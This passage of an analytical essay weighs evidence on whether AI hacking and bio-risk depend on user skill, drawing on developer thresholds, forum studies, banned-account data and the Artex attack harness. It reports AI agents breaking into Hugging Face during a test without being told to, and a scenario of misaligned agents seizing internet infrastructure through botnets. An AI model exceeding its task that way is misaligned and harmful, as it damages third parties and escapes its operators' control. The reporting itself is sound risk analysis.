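| OpenAI, cyber, High | Remove the bottlenecks that keep attacks small, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets | Not specified |
| OpenAI, cyber, Critical | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets | At most, someone who states a general goal |
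| Anthropic, CB-1 | Significantly help with obtaining and deploying known weapons that could cause a catastrophe | People with basic technical backgrounds, such as a first degree in STEM |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | Replace world-leading specialists in developing a novel weapon from start to finish | A well-resourced team without those specialists |

The CB-1 wording follows *CB Threat Models*, a set of notes on Anthropic's policy, and the CB-2 wording follows ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*.

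None of these thresholds is about the ordinary user. Even OpenAI's "novice" has some relevant training, like the STEM graduate in Amodei's warning. OpenAI also limits its scheme to severe harm, which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Helping a teenager empty a few hundred bank accounts would not be enough for a model to reach a threshold. A model below High can therefore still be dangerous in unskilled hands.

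In biology, the lower level covers beginners copying a known weapon, and the upper level mainly covers specialists inventing a new one. In hacking, the user matters less at each higher level and hardly at all at Critical. If a model meets the Critical definition, an unskilled person with unrestricted access to it can attack hardened systems, so the strong form of the claim is false for that model.

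OpenAI's High threshold in biology has an unusual baseline, the tools available in 2021. The 2025 laboratory trial, by contrast, compared AI with the internet of 2025. Because OpenAI's baseline is fixed, small gains from one model to the next add up, and a model may reach High even if it is barely more helpful than a free rival. High is therefore a reasonable measure of how much the available tools have improved since 2021, but it doesn't show well how much a single new model adds.

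Anthropic (2026) revised CB-2, its upper threshold, on 26 May to more closely match the threat it was worried about. According to ConductAtlas, the older wording was about assisting moderately resourced teams with expert backing, and Anthropic calls the change a clarification. The new wording seems harder to meet, because a model could help such a team a great deal without replacing the world's best specialists.

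In June 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 did not cross the CB-2 threshold, but said this judgement was much less clear than for earlier models. It added that without safeguards the model could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". This statement is closer to the threshold's old wording than to the new, although it does not specify novel weapons. Outsiders can't tell from it whether Mythos 5 would have crossed the old threshold.

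### What "cannot rule out" means

When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stricter safeguards than it had to any earlier model. According to a summary of Anthropic's *System card* (2025), the company could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold for those safeguards, which was substantially increasing the ability of people with a basic STEM background to obtain, produce or deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, says that someone could try to make something like COVID or a more dangerous flu, and that the company's modelling suggested "this might be possible". The safeguards could apply before anyone had done so.

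A company can sensibly act on such a weak finding because leaving a dangerous model unprotected does far more harm than adding unnecessary safeguards. Suppose safeguards do 1 unit of harm, counting both money and blocked honest work, and leaving a dangerous model unprotected does 50. If the model has the dangerous ability with probability p, doing nothing causes 50p units of harm on average, so safeguards are worth having once p exceeds 2%. These numbers are invented, but they show why a company may treat a threshold as reached when it thinks the model is probably still below it. The announcement therefore doesn't establish that novices can now build weapons.

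Karnofsky pointed out in 2024 that most tests for dangerous abilities were much easier than the dangerous task itself, so once a model passes them all, its developer can no longer rule out the danger but still can't confirm it. He proposed adding "limit evals", the hardest tests that anyone could run in practice, such as having a model guide an amateur through a safe task as difficult as making a weapon. If a model did well even on those, he thought, developers should arguably assume a strong possibility that it had the dangerous ability.

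The Active Site trial was close to a limit eval, and novices using that summer's models did no better on its main measure than novices without them. Yet Anthropic and OpenAI were already applying their novice-level safeguards to models released in the same months. These facts are compatible because the trial could not rule out that the models doubled a small chance of success, and the companies were acting on a possibility. But the companies' declarations are weak evidence against the claim that AI is dangerous only in skilled or malicious hands. When explaining these safeguards, Anthropic described the possibility of AI helping individuals to make and use such weapons as "uncertain and not yet empirically established".

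OpenAI's procedure leaves room for judgement too. It sets scores in advance that indicate a model may have crossed a threshold, but the decision also "reflects holistic judgment" about all the evidence. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, and the company's leaders approve or reject it. They have commercial reasons to decide either way, since declaring that a model has crossed a threshold delays the product but advertises how powerful it is.

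A sceptic can add that such a declaration could never be proved wrong, because if no attack follows, the company can credit its safeguards. The complaint is fair for the 2025 biology declarations but less so for OpenAI's 2026 hacking declaration, where the company went from being unable to rule out an ability to demonstrating much of it.

### From High to Critical

| Date | Model | The company's decision |
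|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic can't rule out substantial help to people with basic STEM training |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT Agent | OpenAI rates it High in biology |
| February 2026 | An OpenAI model | OpenAI treats a model as High in cyber for the first time |
| June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic treats CB-1 as reached and judges CB-2 not crossed, with less confidence than before |
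| 7 August 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI can't rule out Critical in cyber |
| 1 September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI rates it Critical in cyber |
| September 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic's position is the same: CB-1 reached, CB-2 not crossed |

The August announcement, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), was based on evaluations from "the past few days" and a conclusion the company had reached the night before. By September OpenAI had more evidence, and its *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra got a perfect score on a public test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because those flaws might have appeared in Astra's training data, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had become public between June and August. Astra far outperformed GPT-5.6 Sol on it and also used two flaws that nobody had reported.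 In assessments led by human experts, Astra found new flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks.

Even this leaves room for judgement. One part of the Critical definition requires attacks on "many" hardened critical systems, and OpenAI's examples are a browser and an operating system. Astra's later success on AISI's undefended Zero Energy network gives some outside support for the other part, which is carrying out a new kind of attack from a general goal.

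In its 2025 framework, OpenAI said it expected to update the text before any model reached Critical and promised to halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in mid-August that a rewrite was under way and that new monitoring added about 20% in computing overhead. On 1 September OpenAI applied the existing definition to Astra. By then it had paused the Astra work that did not meet its new security controls, paused some training for two weeks, and then continued smaller-scale work. Whether that amounts to the promised halt depends on when the model reached the threshold and when the safeguards were adequate, both of which OpenAI decides.

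Anthropic's September finding on biology is harder to check. MCNAIR notes that most of the case for keeping Mythos 5.1 below CB-2 rests on people who tried to get dangerous help from it and found its strategic judgement, ideas and technical guidance inadequate. The newest automated test for CB-2 that the reviewers knew of dated from May. Anthropic judged that a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, gave limited help to people who lacked the ability, but it was uncertain how much the model might speed up people who already had expertise. At CB-2, the upper level, the company is concerned with capable teams, which fits the claim better than CB-1 does.

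Since October the announcements have mostly concerned access and procedure. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November. That month, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described a safety review before each stage of a model's development and gave GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model the company had held back. OpenAI also wants thresholds that all developers share. Its *People must remain in control of the future* suggests thresholds that would not mention the user's skill. They would be based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and the first would depend on whether people can still monitor the model.

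### Whether the danger came without warning

People who say that AI becomes dangerous "quickly and without warning" may mean that an ability jumped above its trend, that the developer said nothing before release, or that forecasters did not predict it, and the record is different for each.

OpenAI's models reached its High threshold for cybersecurity roughly when the trend suggested they would. GPT-5 scored 27% on a capture-the-flag exercise in August 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). In December OpenAI said it expected scores to keep rising and would plan as though each new model could be High, and the first High model arrived two months later. It is harder to judge whether the Critical threshold was on trend. AISI's estimates of the length of tasks models could complete were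 already above both its trend lines in the spring, so faster progress was visible by then. But the definition of Critical contains no score, so an outsider could not have predicted its date by extending a trend line.

OpenAI announced all three of its steps in advance. It warned in June 2025 that its models were approaching High in biology, about a month before it released ChatGPT Agent. Its December warning about cyber came about two months before the first model rated High in that area, and 25 days passed between the two Astra announcements. It is wrong to say these steps came "without warning" if that means nobody outside the company knew before release.

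The notice was still short. A few weeks may be enough to prepare a launch, but no hospital can replace its old software that quickly. OpenAI itself had little notice in August, when its staff were already working with the model. A warning that every new model might be High is also easy to ignore, because it gives no date. Each announcement also covers only one company. OpenAI complains that it makes such decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards, so its openness is no guide to a competitor's next model.

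Forecasters did worst in biology. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters for *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025). The median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if a model matched a team of top virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. Most of the experts expected models to reach that level only after 2030, but later tests with SecureBio indicated that OpenAI's o3 had reached it by April 2025.

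This doesn't necessarily mean that the current risk is 1.5% a year, because the experts were imagining a model of the 2030s, which they may have expected to be better at much else besides answering questions. Forecasters of the 2025 laboratory trial made the opposite error, overestimating how much the models would help beginners. The danger therefore seems to have arrived years early if judged only by the test scores, but late if judged only by the trial.

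The same experts thought that mandatory screening of DNA orders, together with strong safeguards on models, would bring the risk back down to about 0.4%. If they are right, how long those safeguards last matters more than exactly when a model passed the test.

### Warnings about the months ahead

In June 2026 the Five Eyes intelligence alliance warned that models capable of enabling highly sophisticated attacks on governments, businesses and infrastructure could emerge within months, Anadolu Agency reported. OpenAI rated Astra Critical within about three months, so the warning's claim about ability has held up well. It was arguably hardly a forecast, though, because Mythos Preview had already completed a simulated attack on a company network in April, and "could" gives no probability. The warning also concerned what models could do, not how often attackers would succeed.

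Amodei went further in a September 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote it after OpenAI's agents broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. According to Rai's summary in *Dario Amodei to Sam Altman*, he warned that a more capable group of similarly misaligned agents could take over large parts of the internet within six to 12 months, using a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers), and that the damage could reach hundreds of billions of dollars. This scenario involves no malicious user, so it would refute even the weak form of the claim.

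For that to happen, the agents must be more capable than July's, misaligned in a similar way, numerous, and able to keep control of the machines while defenders all over the world try to remove them. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, took a somewhat milder view in October. He called the recent incidents warning shots and said that current systems can't yet cause damage on the scale that may become possible in the coming years, though he thought major incidents could come as early as 2027. Hughes and colleagues' complaint about "criti-hype" applies here as well, since Amodei sells the technology he is warning about. His window runs until September 2027, and the few months so far provide little evidence of whether he is right.

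Rai also describes a survey by MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland, in which 272 experts assessed 24 kinds of AI risk. Even assuming practical countermeasures, they gave AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks a 12% chance of causing a catastrophe, such as more than a million deaths or losses above $100 billion, within five years. That is about 2.5% a year. The estimate covers states and armies as well as lone attackers, so it can't show how much of the danger comes from unskilled people.

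### How long restricted access lasts

Both companies now restrict who may use a model's full abilities, to try to make the danger depend on the user again. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) explains that Anthropic sells one model under two names. The public version, Fable 5.2, blocks high-risk hacking tasks and most biology research. Organisations must apply for Mythos 5.2, which has looser limits.

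Anthropic gave Claude Opus 5.5 ten multistage hacking challenges, five times each, with the safeguards set for different kinds of customer, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026). For a user without special access, the safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. Four attempts succeeded with the access Anthropic gives approved defenders, and 34 succeeded with the access it gives approved professional attackers, who test systems with permission. The model was the same throughout, so the difference came from the account's permissions.

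Such controls probably stop beginners more reliably than specialists. Anthropic says that sophisticated actors know how to make dangerous biological tasks look like ordinary research. As long as the controls work, they make it more true that AI is dangerous only in skilled or malicious hands, because the people most likely to get past them are skilled and malicious.

They hold only until someone releases an open-weight model of similar ability. In 2026, AISI estimated that open-weight models lag four to seven months behind in hacking. In October 2025, Epoch AI had put the average lag in general ability at about three months. Counting AISI's range from OpenAI's announcements, open-weight models would reach High in cyber between June and September 2026, and Astra's level between January and April 2027. With a three-month lag, they would reach Astra's level in December 2026.

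These dates are rough, because the lag may differ after a sudden jump in ability. Anthropic is also trying to stop other developers from training models on Claude's outputs without permission, which is called illicit distillation. If open-weight developers depend on this practice, stopping it could lengthen the lag.

In hacking, defenders can use the warning time to find and fix flaws. Partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's early-access programme for selected organisations, found at least 129,000 verified flaws in their own systems between April and July 2026. Brian Grinstead, an engineer at Mozilla, says that each round of work with Claude has left fewer and subtler flaws in Firefox. He also says that Mythos 5.2 found roughly twice as many flaws as the previous version, so there were still more to find. Somebody then has to fix each flaw, and every user has to install the fix. In August,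 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and dozens of other organisations said in an open letter that perhaps only months remained for such work, and pointed to hospitals and public institutions that still run outdated software.

Governments could use the time after a developer's warning to introduce better screening of DNA orders, but biology has no equivalent of a software patch. For the abilities of mid-2025 models, that time may already have run out. More than a year after OpenAI rated ChatGPT Agent "High", several open-weight models score far above human virologists on the text questions of the Virology Capabilities Test. If the 2025 models could help novices make weapons, people can probably now download models that can do the same. The laboratory trial tentatively suggests that the 2025 models could not, in which case little has been lost so far.

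An open-weight release could weaken the safeguards on closed models too. OpenAI's framework allows the company to relax its requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable protection. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, judge that relaxing the requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce the change publicly. It must also remain more protective than the other developer.

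## What real attackers have done with AI

Developers' thresholds describe what a model could do for an attacker. Evidence of what criminals actually do with AI comes from conversations on hacking forums, accounts that AI companies have banned, and files that intruders left unprotected. Each source covers some kinds of people and misses others, which explains much of the apparent disagreement among the sources.

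### Conversations on criminal forums

Cybercrime researchers Hughes and colleagues found that AI coding tools mostly help criminals who already have skills. They drew on CrimeBB, a database of more than 100 million posts from underground forums and chat channels, and searched it for terms such as "GPT", "Claude" and "vibe coding", which means having AI write a program from a description in plain language. They kept the 97,895 threads that started between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and 10 December 2025. Software grouped these threads by topic, and two researchers read 3,203 of them. One of the two also went through more than 20,000 other discussions.

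Hughes and colleagues drew 300 of the 3,203 threads at random and another 300 from across the topics. A language model picked out the other 2,603 because they seemed to be about coding or hacking with AI, but about a fifth turned out to be irrelevant. These 2,603 threads made up less than 3% of the full collection. Hughes and colleagues say that they alone would have given a "wholly misleading" picture, because they were full of AI coding, while the random threads showed that other uses were far more common. News reports of AI hacking need the same caution, because they are selected even more strongly for striking cases.

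Beginners on the forums got little from AI coding tools because they already had many ready-made scripts that other people had tested, and chatbot code was seldom better. Forum members with some programming skill did find the tools useful, mostly for ordinary programming unrelated to hacking. They told beginners that AI can help fix code only if the person using it understands the code well enough to notice which part is broken. Hughes and colleagues found no credible account of anyone using a language model to discover a new software flaw or make malicious software meaningfully better.

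Members were very excited about "Dark AI", chatbots that sellers advertised as free of restrictions and trained for crime. They asked for free access and speculated about the future, but the researchers saw no significant evidence that beginners had learned to hack with these products or built working tools with them. People claiming to be the developers of one such chatbot eventually admitted that it was just an unrestricted ChatGPT. New members wanted the company of other hackers as much as instruction, and chatbots are a poor substitute for that.

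Safeguards seem to be one reason beginners have had so little success. From late 2024, members complained that ways around the restrictions on mainstream models had become hard to find and usually stopped working within days or a week. Hughes and colleagues, who are otherwise critical of AI companies, conclude that safeguards add enough cost and trouble to hold back large-scale misuse by beginners, even though a determined person can defeat them.

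AI made more difference in crimes that need little technical skill. Members used it to fill spam websites, run fake social media accounts and talk to the victims of romance scams, though most of these schemes still took a lot of human work and earned little. In 2023 one seller offered to turn a photograph of any woman into a fake nude image for a dollar. Customers needed no skill, but their willingness to pay suggests that most of them couldn't make such images themselves. In early 2026 the image generator Grok removed that obstacle by letting its users produce sexualised images of real people with few restrictions. For harassment of this kind, the strong form of the claim is false, since an unskilled person with bad intentions can do real harm to a victim. The damage is much smaller than that from an attack on a hospital or a power grid, however.

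Hughes and colleagues later added conversations up to 10 July 2026, bringing the total to 175,290 threads, and read a further sample of 575. From January, forum members adopted Claude in large numbers, again mainly for generic programming. Beginners still complained that they couldn't get anything useful out of it. Members who discussed agents mostly wanted them for dull administrative work. Members also often complained that they had finished a project with AI but couldn't make money from it.

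Anyone can join these forums, so the study is weak evidence about invitation-only groups, large gangs or government hackers. Someone with a profitable new method also has good reason to keep it secret. Hughes and colleagues reply that if AI had brought real gains, a market in AI-based tools and services would have appeared on the forums, as happened with earlier innovations. That is a fair argument about products that people sell to one another, but it is weaker for someone who downloads a free AI agent, uses it and tells nobody.

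### Accounts that Anthropic banned

AI companies can see some of this private activity. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026, and gave each a risk score from 0 to 100. The share of accounts scored as medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% in the first six months to 56.1% in the second six months.

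The score adds up points for how threatening the user seems, how much the model contributed, and how much harm resulted or could have. An account can therefore score highly on one part and very low on another. For example, Guru and colleagues want their system to flag an inexperienced user who means no harm but accidentally creates a working attack tool while experimenting. The score measures how much an account should worry Anthropic, so a rise from 33.5% to 56.1% doesn't mean that 1.7 times as many attacks succeeded.

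Some of the rise may come from better detection, as Guru and colleagues acknowledge. If the mix of people misusing Claude had stayed the same all year, Anthropic would have had to become about two and a half times better at catching riskier accounts, relative to low-risk ones, for the riskier accounts' share to rise from 33.5% to 56.1%. That would be a large improvement in six months, so better detection probably doesn't explain the whole rise, but it could explain a good part of it.

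People's requests to Claude changed less than the scores did. The median account used it for 16 techniques in both halves of the year. Requests for help finding user accounts inside a hacked network rose by 8.9%, and requests for help with phishing, which attackers use to get in, fell by 8.6%. Over the whole year, 560 of the 832 accounts used Claude to write malicious software, and only 54 used it to move from machine to machine inside a network. Those 54 had the highest average score of any group the researchers identified by technique. Most people were therefore still using Claude to prepare for attacks, while a growing minority used it during them.

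Attackers' skill made little difference to their risk scores. Guru and colleagues rated each user's technical sophistication and found a correlation of only 0.28 between that rating and the rest of the risk score, so skill accounted for about 8% of the variation. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) adds that the least skilled users used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. Because this gap is small, Claude seems to be supplying much of the skill that beginners lack.

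Skill may matter more than these figures suggest. Anthropic chose the 832 accounts because it had enough detail about what each had done. A beginner who gave up after two questions would have left too little to analyse, so the beginners in the data are probably those who got furthest. The best attackers may also be missing, because they are better at hiding what they do. Leaving out the weakest beginners and the most careful experts would make the two groups look more alike than they are. The number of techniques someone tries also doesn't measure how well those techniques work.

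Guru and colleagues think the most dangerous users differ from others in the harness they build. Their example is an espionage campaign, probably run by a government, that Anthropic disrupted in November 2025. It received the maximum risk score of 100, although it used 30 techniques, no more than dozens of medium-risk accounts did. Its operators had built software that let Claude carry out most stages of an attack in sequence, with people stepping in only at a few important moments. Building this software took expertise, so on that evidence alone, the most dangerous use of AI was still in skilled hands.

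By September 2026 Anthropic thought this had changed. Its next threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), states that "Sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers". The company says that every class of attacker it investigated had adopted the method of the 2025 campaign, and that anyone can now download software that does much the same job. Its examples include a politically motivated hacker, several people seeking money, and a state spy. Each attacked many victims in a way that would have needed a skilled team a year earlier.

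The examples don't fully support that headline, because they show that one person can now do the work of several, not that the person can be unskilled. One French-speaking criminal ran an automated system on ten rented servers that searched 1.8 million phone apps for login details the makers had left exposed. He carelessly revealed the address of one of his own servers, but he was hardly a beginner. The Russian-speaking spy belonged to a group that apparently works for a state. Anthropic also says it chose its most notable cases and that they "aren’t typical misuse". Outsiders can't check the company's judgements of skill, because it hasn't published the conversations behind them.

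### A beginner who left his logs behind

The best public evidence about an unskilled attacker comes from one who broke into a server, put his AI agents on it and used it to attack other targets. The server's owner noticed, downloaded the attacker's entire working directory, and gave it to the security researchers at OALABS. OALABS's *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies* describes more than 1,000 sessions with two programming agents, mostly Anthropic's Claude Code and occasionally OpenAI's Codex, and records of breaches at 14 or more companies. The agents scouted for targets, broke in and copied data. The attacker hadn't even installed Claude himself, but was using a copy that had belonged to a software developer, whose own server an intruder had broken into in February 2026.

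Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026) describes the attacker as having little ability, and the logs mostly support this. According to flyingpenguin's *Mythos Buster*, he typed short, misspelt requests and edited his résumé on a server he had hacked. He also accidentally confirmed his home internet address to the agent. TechRadar's *A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex* reports that the logs contained enough information to identify him and trace him to Addis Ababa. The short requests are weak evidence of low skill, since an expert in a hurry might type the same thing. The résumé is stronger evidence, since very few experts would put their own on a victim's machine.

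Even so, he wasn't an ordinary user. He knew that there were servers worth attacking, had at least one of his own, and used the right term when he asked whether an attacker could get control of a machine. He belongs with the script kiddies in the table of four users. His victims were real companies, so the case counts against the strong form of the claim. It also makes RAND's laboratory result more believable, because there too an agent completed attacks from instructions that contained no expertise. He used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2-Codex, which were already at least a generation behind the best available models.

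The logs don't show how he would have done without AI. Unskilled people broke into companies with borrowed tools long before there were chatbots, and there is no similar attacker to compare him with who had the same targets and only a search engine. Given OALABS's description of how much the agents did, he probably couldn't have carried out all 14 breaches alone, but AI might have made the difference in anywhere from a few of them to all of them.

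He also seems to have been better at getting in than at knowing what to do next. He asked Claude to estimate what ransom the stolen data might bring, and it ranked the companies by dollar value in a report called "Goldmine". These estimates don't show that he was paid. Hughes and colleagues argue that technical skill is a small part of profitable cybercrime, and that the harder work is running the business and turning stolen goods into money. An agent may therefore help someone break into a company before it can help them live off the proceeds or avoid arrest. This limits how long such a person can carry on, but it doesn't help companies whose data has already been stolen.

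Recovered logs over-represent careless people, because careful attackers don't leave their logs where others can find them. Cisco Talos, the threat intelligence group of the network company Cisco, studied a larger collection and found that novices could create malicious tools but had limited success with them, while advanced users built "astonishing capabilities". Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports that the people in these logs had all levels of skill and mostly used closed models.

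Cisco's finding fits the forum study better than it fits Anthropic's headline, since Cisco and the forum study both found that skilled people gained most. It doesn't contradict the OALABS case. If two out of 100 beginners succeed in attacking companies with an agent, "limited success" fairly describes the group, but each of the two may still have 14 victims.

### Artex, a harness that anyone could download

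In July 2026 a Chinese security engineer using the name "Autumn-27" published a tool called Artex on the code-sharing site GitHub. It was made for penetration testing, in which security staff attack a network with the owner's permission to find its weaknesses. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* explains that Artex is a harness for a group of agents and has no AI model of its own. It connects to an outside company's model, such as Claude, GPT, Grok or the Chinese models DeepSeek, GLM and Kimi. The user types a goal in plain language, and the agents plan and carry out the steps, from scouting a network to stealing data, with little further help.

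Criminals and spies were using the harness by August. Its developer removed it from GitHub on 8 October after reports of abuse, saying that he had meant it only for authorised testing and had no part in the attacks. By then people had made more than 12,000 copies, by the security company Datadog's count. The copies are still circulating, along with modified versions and a commercial edition called Artex PRO. This is a clear example of a harness letting people use abilities that models already had, and its developer could not recall it, just as developers cannot recall open-weight models.

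On 13 November the FBI issued an advisory to businesses about Artex, an AI hacking tool. iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* quotes it as saying that Artex enables people "with minimal technical expertise to conduct complex, multi-target operations simultaneously". The FBI added that some intrusions had gone from choosing a target to gaining privileged access, the kind of control administrators have, in under three hours. If the FBI is right about the expertise needed, Artex gives unskilled attackers an ability that used to require a skilled team, which the strong form of the claim rules out.

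The attacks that investigators have described so far involve a different sort of user.

| Who used Artex | What happened | Evidence of skill |
|---|---|---|
| Storm-0940, a group that Microsoft calls aligned with the Chinese state | Attack on users of ConnectWise, which makes software for managing other companies' computers; at least 162 customer systems breached | State-aligned group, so probably skilled |
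| Vapor Panda, a Chinese espionage group | More than 200 organisations targeted in 14 countries, at least nine breached | Espionage group, so probably skilled |
| A Chinese-speaking attacker | Three South Korean banks attacked; personal data of about 67,000 people exposed | Unclear; combined Artex with Claude Code |
| Seven suspects whom South Korean police arrested | More than 90 organisations attacked, about 8.2 million records stolen | Unclear |
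| Storm-3358, a criminal group based in Cambodia | Banks and other financial firms attacked since October | Unclear; organised and after money |

Nobody in the table is known to be a beginner. The FBI's sentence describes what Artex makes possible. It is plausible because Artex requires little of its user, but the named cases don't demonstrate it. Freedom Bunker's *Chinese-Built AI Hacking Machine Lets Any Idiot Infiltrate Systems* (2026) has a headline that goes well beyond those cases, and its best-known example is the state-aligned group. The OALABS attacker is a documented beginner, but he used ordinary programming agents instead of Artex. Together, the two kinds of case make it likely that some beginners are succeeding with Artex or soon will, but an identified example would be much better evidence.

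State groups interested in Artex already have skilled people, so they presumably want it for speed and scale. As an invented example, suppose an expert working by hand tries 20 companies a month and gets into 30% of them, or six. A harness that tries 2,000 a month and gets into only 5% breaches 100. A tool could therefore be worse than the expert at any one target and still multiply the damage. In that case, AI has made skilled attackers more dangerous, which is consistent with the claim that AI is dangerous only in skilled or malicious hands.

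### How much the Artex figures prove

The widely quoted three-hour figure is for the fastest intrusions, and IBTimes Australia's *FBI Sounds Alarm as Artex AI Hacking Tool Breaches Networks* reports that security experts warned against reading it as an average. Soha's *FBI cảnh báo tin tặc lợi dụng công cụ AI ARTEX*, a Vietnamese report on the advisory, traces the figure to Microsoft's data and says the FBI gave no total for organisations breached.

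The advisory also mentions more than 1,600 Artex control panels that anyone could reach over the internet in early November. The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* attributes that count to the security company Censys. Some of those panels surely belong to security teams, students and curious programmers, because Artex is a working tool for legal testing, but the FBI believes that many more panels sit behind firewalls where a scan can't find them. The count is therefore neither a maximum nor a minimum for the number of criminals using Artex. The 12,000 copies on GitHub are an even weaker measure of criminal use, since copying a project there takes a few seconds and people who copy it may never run it.

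Accounts differ on what happened to more than 2,250 customer systems in the ConnectWise attack. Infosecurity Magazine writes that the attack "enabled access" to them, while Microsoft, as quoted by Freedom Bunker, says the group tried to sign in to them. The security company Huntress identified at least 162 that the attackers breached, or about 7% of 2,250. The figures for Vapor Panda also conflict. iAfrica reports that the security company CrowdStrike found at least nine breaches among more than 200 targets, or under 5%, while The Vanguard USA attributes to CrowdStrike a figure of about 140 breached targets in 11 days. The two figures may measure different things. On the lower figures, more than 90% of the attempts failed or left no trace that investigators have found.

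A high failure rate would protect most organisations better than it would protect society as a whole, because some attacks would still succeed. Failing 19 times out of 20 discourages a person who has to do each attack by hand. A harness, the software that runs the AI model, can keep making attempts after repeated failures, and its operator may only need to look at the ones that worked.

Common weaknesses were enough for the attackers. The South Korean institutions lacked basic protections such as multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. The FBI says that Artex is especially good at finding neglected systems, such as supplier portals, old services and apps for employees. It also produces a lot of suspicious traffic, so an alert security team may notice it, though perhaps not in time to react. Familiar precautions therefore still work, but many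 organisations have never taken them.

Artex also weakens the protection that safeguards gave on the forums, because it works with models from many companies and its users depend less on any one company's rules. The FBI found that attackers' copies of Artex mostly ran on Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's Flash family, which the FBI described as capable and cheap, with few visible safeguards. The OALABS attacker and everyone in Anthropic's reports used American models, so the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, was wrong when he told CNBC that AI attacks were all coming from Chinese models.

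Paying for the models is not much of an obstacle either. Amazon recorded Artex agents attacking its decoy systems between 3 October and 5 November. In the largest campaign, the attackers stole the access keys that companies use to pay for AI models, then used them to run the agents that looked for more keys. Amazon has moderate confidence that several separate groups linked to China were responsible for the activity it saw.

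### Whether the forum study and the Artex reports conflict

The forum study found that beginners got little from AI. Four months after the last conversation in the study, the FBI warned that people with minimal expertise could run complex attacks. The dates explain most of this conflict. Hughes and colleagues stopped collecting conversations on 10 July 2026, Artex appeared the same month, and the first attacks the FBI mentions were in August. Forum members had mainly been discussing chatbots and programming assistants, which left the user to plan the attack, whereas Artex does much of the planning. Most known Artex users are also the sort of people who wouldn't discuss their work on an open forum.

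Hughes and colleagues had imagined, at the extreme end of their forecasts, a "cybercrime-gang-in-a-box", automated software that would let one person do what now takes a criminal organisation. They considered it hypothetical and saw only slight signs of it in their data. Artex has some of these features, though it handles the break-in and leaves out most of what a gang does afterwards, such as negotiating ransoms and laundering money.

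The two records still conflict for the months they both cover. From about September 2025 to March 2026, Anthropic's researchers saw more users of low and moderate skill working inside hacked networks, while beginners on the forums were complaining that AI was no use to them. Both can be true if most beginners fail. If 10,000 beginners tried to hack something with AI and 100 got into a real network, a researcher reading forums would mostly see the 9,900 who failed. An investigator at an AI company, who looks for accounts that have done something serious, would mostly see the 100 who succeeded.

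Hughes and colleagues asked whether AI was transforming the business of cybercrime, and a success rate of 1% among beginners wouldn't do that. But for the claim that AI is dangerous only in skilled hands, the 100 who succeed matter more than the rate, because each is an unskilled person who has become dangerous. Nobody knows the real numbers. The evidence from before the summer of 2026 consists of one well-documented beginner, an unknown number of others among Anthropic's banned accounts, and a great many who apparently failed.

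The balance may have shifted since then, because the harness has become much easier to get. In November 2025, the most advanced example belonged to a team, probably state-sponsored, that had built it for its own use. Eight months later, a comparable one was free to download. People still chose the targets in both cases, whereas agents have carried out other intrusions that nobody ordered.

Hughes and colleagues expected that real gains for criminals would lead to tools and services being sold, and a commercial edition of Artex now exists. If beginners on forums from August 2026 onwards are buying it, swapping advice about it and reporting successful break-ins, the study's finding about low-skilled users will have gone out of date within months. If they are still complaining, Artex has so far mainly helped people who could already hack.

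## Harm where nobody meant any

AI can be dangerous even when the people using it mean no harm. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of a group of AI agents when they broke into the AI-hosting company Hugging Face, which nobody had told them to do. OpenAI didn't find evidence that the agents were responsible until 20 July, a week after the break-in ended.

### The task OpenAI set

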